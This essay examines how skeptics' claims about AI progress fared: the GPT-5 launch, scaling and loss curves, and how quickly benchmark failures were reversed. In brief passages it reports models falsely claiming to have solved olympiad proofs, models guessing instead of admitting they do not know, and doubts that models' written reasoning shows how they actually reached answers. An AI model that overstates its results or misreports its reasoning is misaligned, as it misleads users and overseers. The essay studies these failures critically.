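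Several of the complaints were about how OpenAI handled the launch rather than the model's ability. In one of the livestream's faulty bar charts, the bar for 52.8 percent was taller than the bar for 69.1 percent. ChatGPT now chose automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model for each question, and Altman said this switch had broken for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring it back, according to Newport, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. About a week after the launch, Altman admitted that the company had botched parts of it.

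The automatic switch existed only in ChatGPT. Developers and testing organizations that accessed the models directly could choose one themselves, so the organizations' test results are a better guide to the model than ChatGPT users' reactions in the first few days. They are also a better guide than the betting market Marcus cites, where OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75 to 14 percent within an hour.

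METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The increase from o3 to GPT-5, over 113 days, implies a doubling about every six and a half months, close to METR's long-run trend of about seven. But these estimates are too uncertain for one launch to confirm or refute the trend. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes but considered anything from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes plausible.

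Results on other tests were similar. Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025) found that GPT-5's advance on the difficult FrontierMath problems was in line with the trend and that its results on one coding benchmark were unimpressive. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, up from about 147 for o3, a rise of roughly 0.8 points a month. The best score rose by about 1.2 points a month over the next seven months, so GPT-5 was a fairly small step even for the period.

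Marcus was close to right when he called GPT-5 barely better than Grok 4, which scored 147 on the same index and beat GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2. He also predicted that GPT-5's lead would last no more than a couple of months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's models on the index in mid-November, a little over three months after GPT-5's launch.

Those figures are evidence of a disappointing launch after OpenAI had promised much more, not evidence that the technology has stopped improving. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the public had already seen most of the progress. If OpenAI had held those models back, GPT-5 would have looked like a large advance. Marcus made part of this argument himself when he wrote that he had expected OpenAI to save the name for something more remarkable.

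### GPT-5 was probably not a bigger model

Marcus took GPT-5's performance as evidence that "pure scaling" would not lead to AGI. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had scaled up the model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each earlier full generation of GPT than for the one before it, but less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

The reason was that post-training had become a better use of the money. Before the reasoning models, companies typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training effective at a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a company cut pretraining roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training could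 be matched by one that used $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training. Because of competition, OpenAI had little time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Doing so would have required more experiments and more training data.

Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, and it describes the factor of ten as rough. If they are right, the GPT-5 launch is not evidence of what happens when a developer uses much more training compute. Skeptics would have had a better case if they had relied on GPT-4.5, which does provide that evidence. OpenAI's decision to train a smaller GPT-5 also partly supports the skeptics, since the company evidently thought more pretraining was the worse investment at the time.

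### What OpenAI's loss record added

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI computes it on its own program code. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes members of the GPT-4.5 team explaining that this code is not available outside the company. The models are therefore unlikely to have been trained on it.

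Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warned that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used, which set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
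|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so better prediction brought more ability. But o3 gained 22 points with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

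GPT-4.5's loss is only 3 percent below GPT-4o's, while the 2020 exponent implies an 11 percent reduction for ten times the computing power. This is weak evidence against the scaling law, because the tenfold figure compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and the exponent came from a different kind of text. Some of the loss also can't be removed by any model, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will type next. If that part were about 0.65, an 11 percent cut in the rest would give GPT-4.5's score. Small differences per token also add up over a whole file. If both losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4.5 gives a typical 1,000-token file e^28, or more than a trillion, times the probability that GPT-4o gives it. Tests like those above are still needed to measure how much useful ability this adds.

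*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out its internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the second rate, loss would fall by the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in about two months.

Under the scaling law, steady growth in computing power would cut the loss by the same percentage every year, so it can't produce a bend like that. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year. With the 2020 exponent and a starting loss of 0.9, that would lower the loss by about 0.07 a year. OpenAI managed a third of this for more than three years and then over twice as much.

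OpenAI's faster progress after a slow period could mean that it was catching up. Gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems, and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the stall of 2024 and 2025 was an engineering failure at one company, and the later speed is a poor basis for forecasts. Mowshowitz mentions another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

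Skeptics can also point out that ability didn't speed up sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break in trend at the point where the loss trend breaks. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Whatever the cause, the mismatch supports Marcus's old objection that loss and useful ability differ. However, o3 shows that ability can also rise a good deal while loss doesn't change.

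### Was scale alone enough?

Kaplan's article is the strongest support for the skeptics from inside a leading company. He writes that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better methods rather than more computing power. Most Claude models from 2026, including some of the best in the world when they came out, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high, which is a reason to treat Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI with some caution too.

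Better algorithms can be written into the scaling law as a multiplier E on computing power:

L = a · (E · C)^(−b)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency, E, improves about sixfold a year. With an exponent of 0.05 and no increase in computing power, C, a sixfold rise in E lowers the loss by almost 9 percent, nearly as much as a tenfold rise in C would.

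Skeptics who said that making the same kind of model bigger would not be enough were largely right about 2023 to 2025. Bigger pretraining runs gave OpenAI one expensive model with modest gains, and the company got much more from reinforcement learning. Marcus went further, concluding from GPT-5 that it was time to move on to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. But the later gains that Kaplan and Epoch AI describe came largely from better ways to train large neural networks, which is work within the current paradigm. Models have also kept improving since Newport asked whether AI might be about as good as it would get for a while. GPT-5 ranked first among 136 models on Epoch AI's index when it came out and now ranks 71st of 242, with a score of 150 against a best of 173.

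Scale remained important. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it trained a smaller flagship model.

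## How long the failures lasted

A finding can be correct for the models studied but wrong for later ones. The time to reversal is the time between the publication of a failure and the first general-purpose model that passes the same test. A pass on a similar test is weaker evidence, because the new questions may be easier or the conditions more generous. Some results have neither kind of pass because nobody ran the test on newer models.

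How long a failure lasted also depends on the pass mark. Models passed ARC-AGI-2 after 13 months if the pass mark is the ARC Prize Foundation's 85 percent, but after 11 months if it is the average participant's score. The Remote Labor Index has no pass mark, so the rise in scores from 2.5 to 41.3 percent counts as a large gain but not as a reversal.

| Result | Published | Outcome by December 2026 | Time to reversal |
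|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remarks in school problems | October 2024 | similar test passed, even by a 2024 model | – |
| Contest problems needing a new method | 2025 | no re-test of newer models | – |
| Proofs for the US olympiad | March 2025 | similar test passed; high scores on the same test | 4 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 grids | March 2025 | same test passed | 13 months |
| Apple's puzzles | June 2025 | similar tests, mixed results | – |
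| Shop run at a loss | June 2025 | similar tests, still losing money | – |
| Programmers slowed by AI | July 2025 | similar trial, unclear result | – |
| "95 percent" with no return | August 2025 | similar surveys, little measured return | – |
| GPT-5's launch | August 2025 | not a repeatable test | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning as a "mirage" | August 2025 | similar test passed after special training | – |
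| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | same test, 41.3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | March 2026 | same test passed, with the provider's harness | 5 months |

### Olympiad proofs

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They began within hours of the problems' release, so the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. The USAMO requires a full proof, whereas AIME and similar contests check only the final answer, which a model can get right by faulty reasoning.

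Each model tried every problem four times. Each of the four judges had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently graded each solution out of 7, with partial credit, and the maximum total score was 42 points.

All six models in the first round scored under 5 percent. Petrov and colleagues later added five more, four of which scored between 19 percent (o4-mini) and 30 percent (a May version of DeepSeek-R1). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 percent, was released before the problems were, so the best model available at the time was never limited to scores under 5 percent.

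The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They dismissed crucial steps as "trivial", assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, and often tried the same wrong strategy on all four attempts. On one problem, the model QwQ worked out that every even number qualified but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed this on reinforcement learning that rewards a single boxed answer, a fault that developers can fix by changing the training.

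Four months later, two companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of comparable difficulty.

| Date | System | Contest | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, best of the first six | US 2025 | 4.8% | Petrov's four judges |
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | US 2025 | 25% | Petrov's four judges |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | US 2025 | 76% | experts working with Google |
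| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | International 2025 | 83% | IMO coordinators |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | International 2025 | 83% | three former medalists |
| August 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | US 2025 | 69% | experts working with Google |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | International 2026 | 100% | three AI models; human experts for six of 24 proofs |

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's system solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, scoring 35 points. OpenAI's system got the same score, which was the minimum for a gold medal that year, according to Scientific American. About 8 percent of human contestants win gold.

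Google had trained its model with new reinforcement learning methods on data that included theorem proving, and the model could explore several solutions at once before answering. Google also gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and hints on approaching IMO questions, which the models tested by Petrov and colleagues didn't have. OpenAI, in an announcement that Willison reproduces, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. Petrov and colleagues had suggested that existing training methods might not be enough for rigorous proofs. The July results fit that suggestion, but the improvement came from more of the same kind of training, with better methods and data.

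Less may have changed in four months than the scores suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals showed greater reliability, not a new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems from 5 to 50. The five solved problems were rated 5 to 25, and the one that both systems missed was rated 50. In May, Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and Epoch AI thought that even o3-mini had much of the necessary raw ability in March. If so, the March test mostly measured how often a model could finish a proof without a gap. But reliability is what skeptics say these systems lack, and each July system got five proofs right in a single submission.

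*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Google study, tested newer models on the same USAMO problems and on 18 new ones written by IMO medalists, with human experts grading the answers. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2 percent on the USAMO problems but 11.1 percent on the new ones. The scores were 52.4 and 15.1 percent for o3, and 69.0 and 61.1 percent for the IMO version of Deep Think.

Solutions to the USAMO had been public since March, so familiarity probably explains much of Grok's score. The new problems may have been harder, but that can't be the main reason Grok did worse on them, because Deep Think's score fell only eight points. Three of Grok's zeros came from failed requests, but excluding them would raise its score on the new problems only to about 13 percent. By date alone, Grok passed Petrov's test in under four months. Deep Think's result is much better evidence of a reversal,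 though Google had also used these problems to evaluate its internal models while preparing for the IMO, which could have favored the version it chose.

Products took longer to catch up. GPT-5 scored only 20 percent on the Google study's advanced problems in September 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that five commercial models produced no fully correct solutions to the 2025 IMO problems, although Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one if the best of its four attempts counts. By February 2026, a system built from off-the-shelf Gemini models had outscored the IMO version of Deep Think on the advanced problems, according to *Escaping the Cognitive Well*.

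The 2026 results are harder to dispute. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 solve the 2026 IMO problems four times each, without tools or a harness. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded, one for each problem. The gold-medal cutoff was 29 points, compared with 35 the year before, which suggests the problems were harder for students. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu also got perfect scores. So the delay was four months for experimental systems and at most 16 months for a released model working without extra help.

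### Counting letters and the "mirage"

The best-known simple failure was counting the r's in "strawberry". In 2024, chatbots often answered two instead of three. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so counting letters requires information about how each token is spelled. The example was a popular demonstration that lacked the fixed word list and scoring rule of a proper test. A developer could fix the answer for "strawberry" without fixing letter counting in general, so a correct answer to that one question is weak evidence of a reversal.

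The Arizona State University paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, which called step-by-step reasoning a "mirage", used a much more careful design. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on made-up letter tasks, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. A model was trained on three of the four ways to combine two operations and then tested on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice, which gives PLEAP.

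The models were perfect on familiar combinations. On the new one, their written working was right every time, but their final answer was right only 0.01 percent of the time. Adding a tiny share of examples of the new combination, about 0.015 percent, quickly fixed the failure.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. In simplified form, it puts a ceiling on a model's expected error on new questions:

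test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

B is the largest possible error, and Δ is the distance between the training and test questions, from 0 to 1. When a combination never appears in training, the two sets don't overlap and Δ is 1. The ceiling is then at least 2B, so the theorem rules out neither success nor failure, and the evidence for the "mirage" has to come from the experiments.

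Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters was far too small to reason, and that applying fixed operations to letters is computation rather than reasoning. Real reasoning models try an approach and switch to another when it isn't working, which these tasks never required. He also pointed out that the paper doesn't compare the models with people. The revised paper partly answers the objection about size by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and two larger existing models.

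A similar experiment in November 2026 had nearly the opposite result. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on short chains of operations such as reversing or rotating a row of symbols. The model practiced one of the operations only by itself. On nine-step chains, it still got 67 to 87 percent right, depending on the operation. Without written steps, it scored under 10 percent.

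This isn't strictly a reversal, because the model had special training and the tasks were different. Qwen3-4B had also learned from a great deal of ordinary text, which Zhao's small models had not, and that may explain much of the difference. The results also give skeptics some support. A model trained only on single steps did worse on longer chains, as Zhao and colleagues had found with their own models. It solved 92 percent of three-step chains but only 22 percent of nine-step chains, where a constant error rate would have given about 77 percent.

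*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding correct final outputs during training improved performance on new combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) replies that better scores prove nothing, since a model can match a rule on every case in a finite test and depart from it on harder ones. Any finite test has this limitation, including one taken by a person. If no score can count as evidence that a system learned a rule, skeptics need some other evidence that people have learned it and models haven't.

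There is a separate dispute about whether the steps a model writes out show how it reached its answer. A model could solve every problem on a test and still give a misleading account of how it did so. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports growing doubt that the written steps show the model's actual reasoning, and Kambhampati calls them "mumblings".

### Failures that remain

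Petrov's judges noticed in 2025 that people usually know when they haven't solved a problem, while models rarely report it. Some leading models still guess instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

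These rates cover only the questions whose answers a model doesn't know, not all the answers it gives. If two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, one with a 59 percent rate gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and one with a 4 percent rate gives about two. Guessing has lasted in some of the best products, but Gemini 4 Argon belongs to the same paradigm, so the low rate is evidence against the claim that every large language model must guess.

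Anthropic's shop agent also remained easy to manipulate after several upgrades. The attempts to exploit it were improvised and date from 2025, so they don't give a failure rate or show how much better the models of late 2026 are.

Perception is a clearer case. Chartography, a benchmark by Surge AI, tests whether models can read values from 100 specialized types of chart. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6 percent from the image alone and 83.0 percent with tools to crop the image and analyze it with code. A related weakness had already appeared at the 2025 olympiad. The first problem was easy for people who could picture removing one side of a triangle of points, but Epoch AI found that the models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish the same step.

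Learning on the job also remains limited, since the system keeps a lesson only if it saves it somewhere. Saved work can still help. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 had to rebuild existing programs over five sessions, starting each session with the code from the last one. The share of hidden tests that its code passed rose from 83 to 93 percent. But a saved program is progress on only one task, and an employee gains more than that from a year in a job.

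### Why the dates can mislead

The three reversals with dates in the table took an average of about seven months. That average underestimates how long the failures lasted because it leaves out every test that models haven't passed, including Apple's puzzles, which have gone 18 months without a clean re-test.

The tests are also an unusual sample of what models can't do. Researchers choose them because current models fail them, and a score near zero can hardly fall. Once a test is well known, developers can train on similar tasks. A reader of Alberto's newsletter argued that companies always beat the ARC tests by building large sets of similar games, and that a high score gained from experience defeats the tests' purpose. Grok 4 Heavy's 65-point gap between public and new olympiad problems fits this argument. Deep Think's gap was eight points, which shows that a high score can also carry over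 to new problems.

Good tests and reinforcement learning both need clear answers and easy scoring, so failures that are easy to test are often the easiest to train away. Scoring rules are much harder to write for whether an agent gave in to a persistent customer or learned from last month's mistakes, so these failures are less likely to become well-known tests and to receive the training that would fix them. Olympiad proofs are an exception, because a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary prose. Epoch AI considered the reliability of the July 2025 proofs important for that reason.

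Old results can mislead in the other direction too, because writers keep citing them after models have improved. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a June 2026 survey, still cites the 2024 study of altered school problems in this way. Slow publication can also mislead readers. The "mirage" paper by Zhao and colleagues appeared online in August 2025 and in conference proceedings in 2026, so a reader who knows only the later date could think its findings describe current models. Citing an old failure is fair if the citation names the models and the date.

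### Do tools prove the skeptics right?

Skeptics reasonably reply to many reversals that the newer systems succeed because they use tools, search and checkers, and that this confirms plain language models were not enough. After GPT-5's launch, Marcus presented neurosymbolic AI as the alternative to language models in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, and he was still arguing for it in 2026. He has also said that companies quietly added symbolic methods to their products.

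If the reply is correct, a system that depends on tools should fail without them, which researchers can test. This prediction holds for reading charts and for carrying out long, exact procedures.

Olympiad mathematics is a stronger test of the reply, because the 2024 systems fit it. Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard that year by working in formal languages, but experts had to translate the problems, and the systems needed two to three days of computation. This was a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends. A year later, Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the time limit, and OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. Opus 5 then got full marks with no tools or harness.

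Exploring several solutions at once is a form of search, and reinforcement learning often relies on automatic checkers during training, as skeptics can point out. But developers use these methods to build and run large neural networks, and the methods are part of the current paradigm. A skeptic who counts them as outside help is criticizing a plain text predictor, which companies no longer offer as their best system.

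GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. In a separate run of the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize let it write and execute code. For a maze with guards, it wrote four separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They support Marcus's view that explicit symbols are useful, though here too a neural network wrote the programs. Astra's 99.9 percent came from a different run, which used the two memory settings but not the code tools.

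The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than skeptics often draw from it. Language models are still poor at some things without tools that they do well with tools, and anyone studying what a network has learned should test it without tools. The gap can also change from one model to the next. On the chart test without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17.0 percent, and its successor, Opus 5, scored 29.6 percent.
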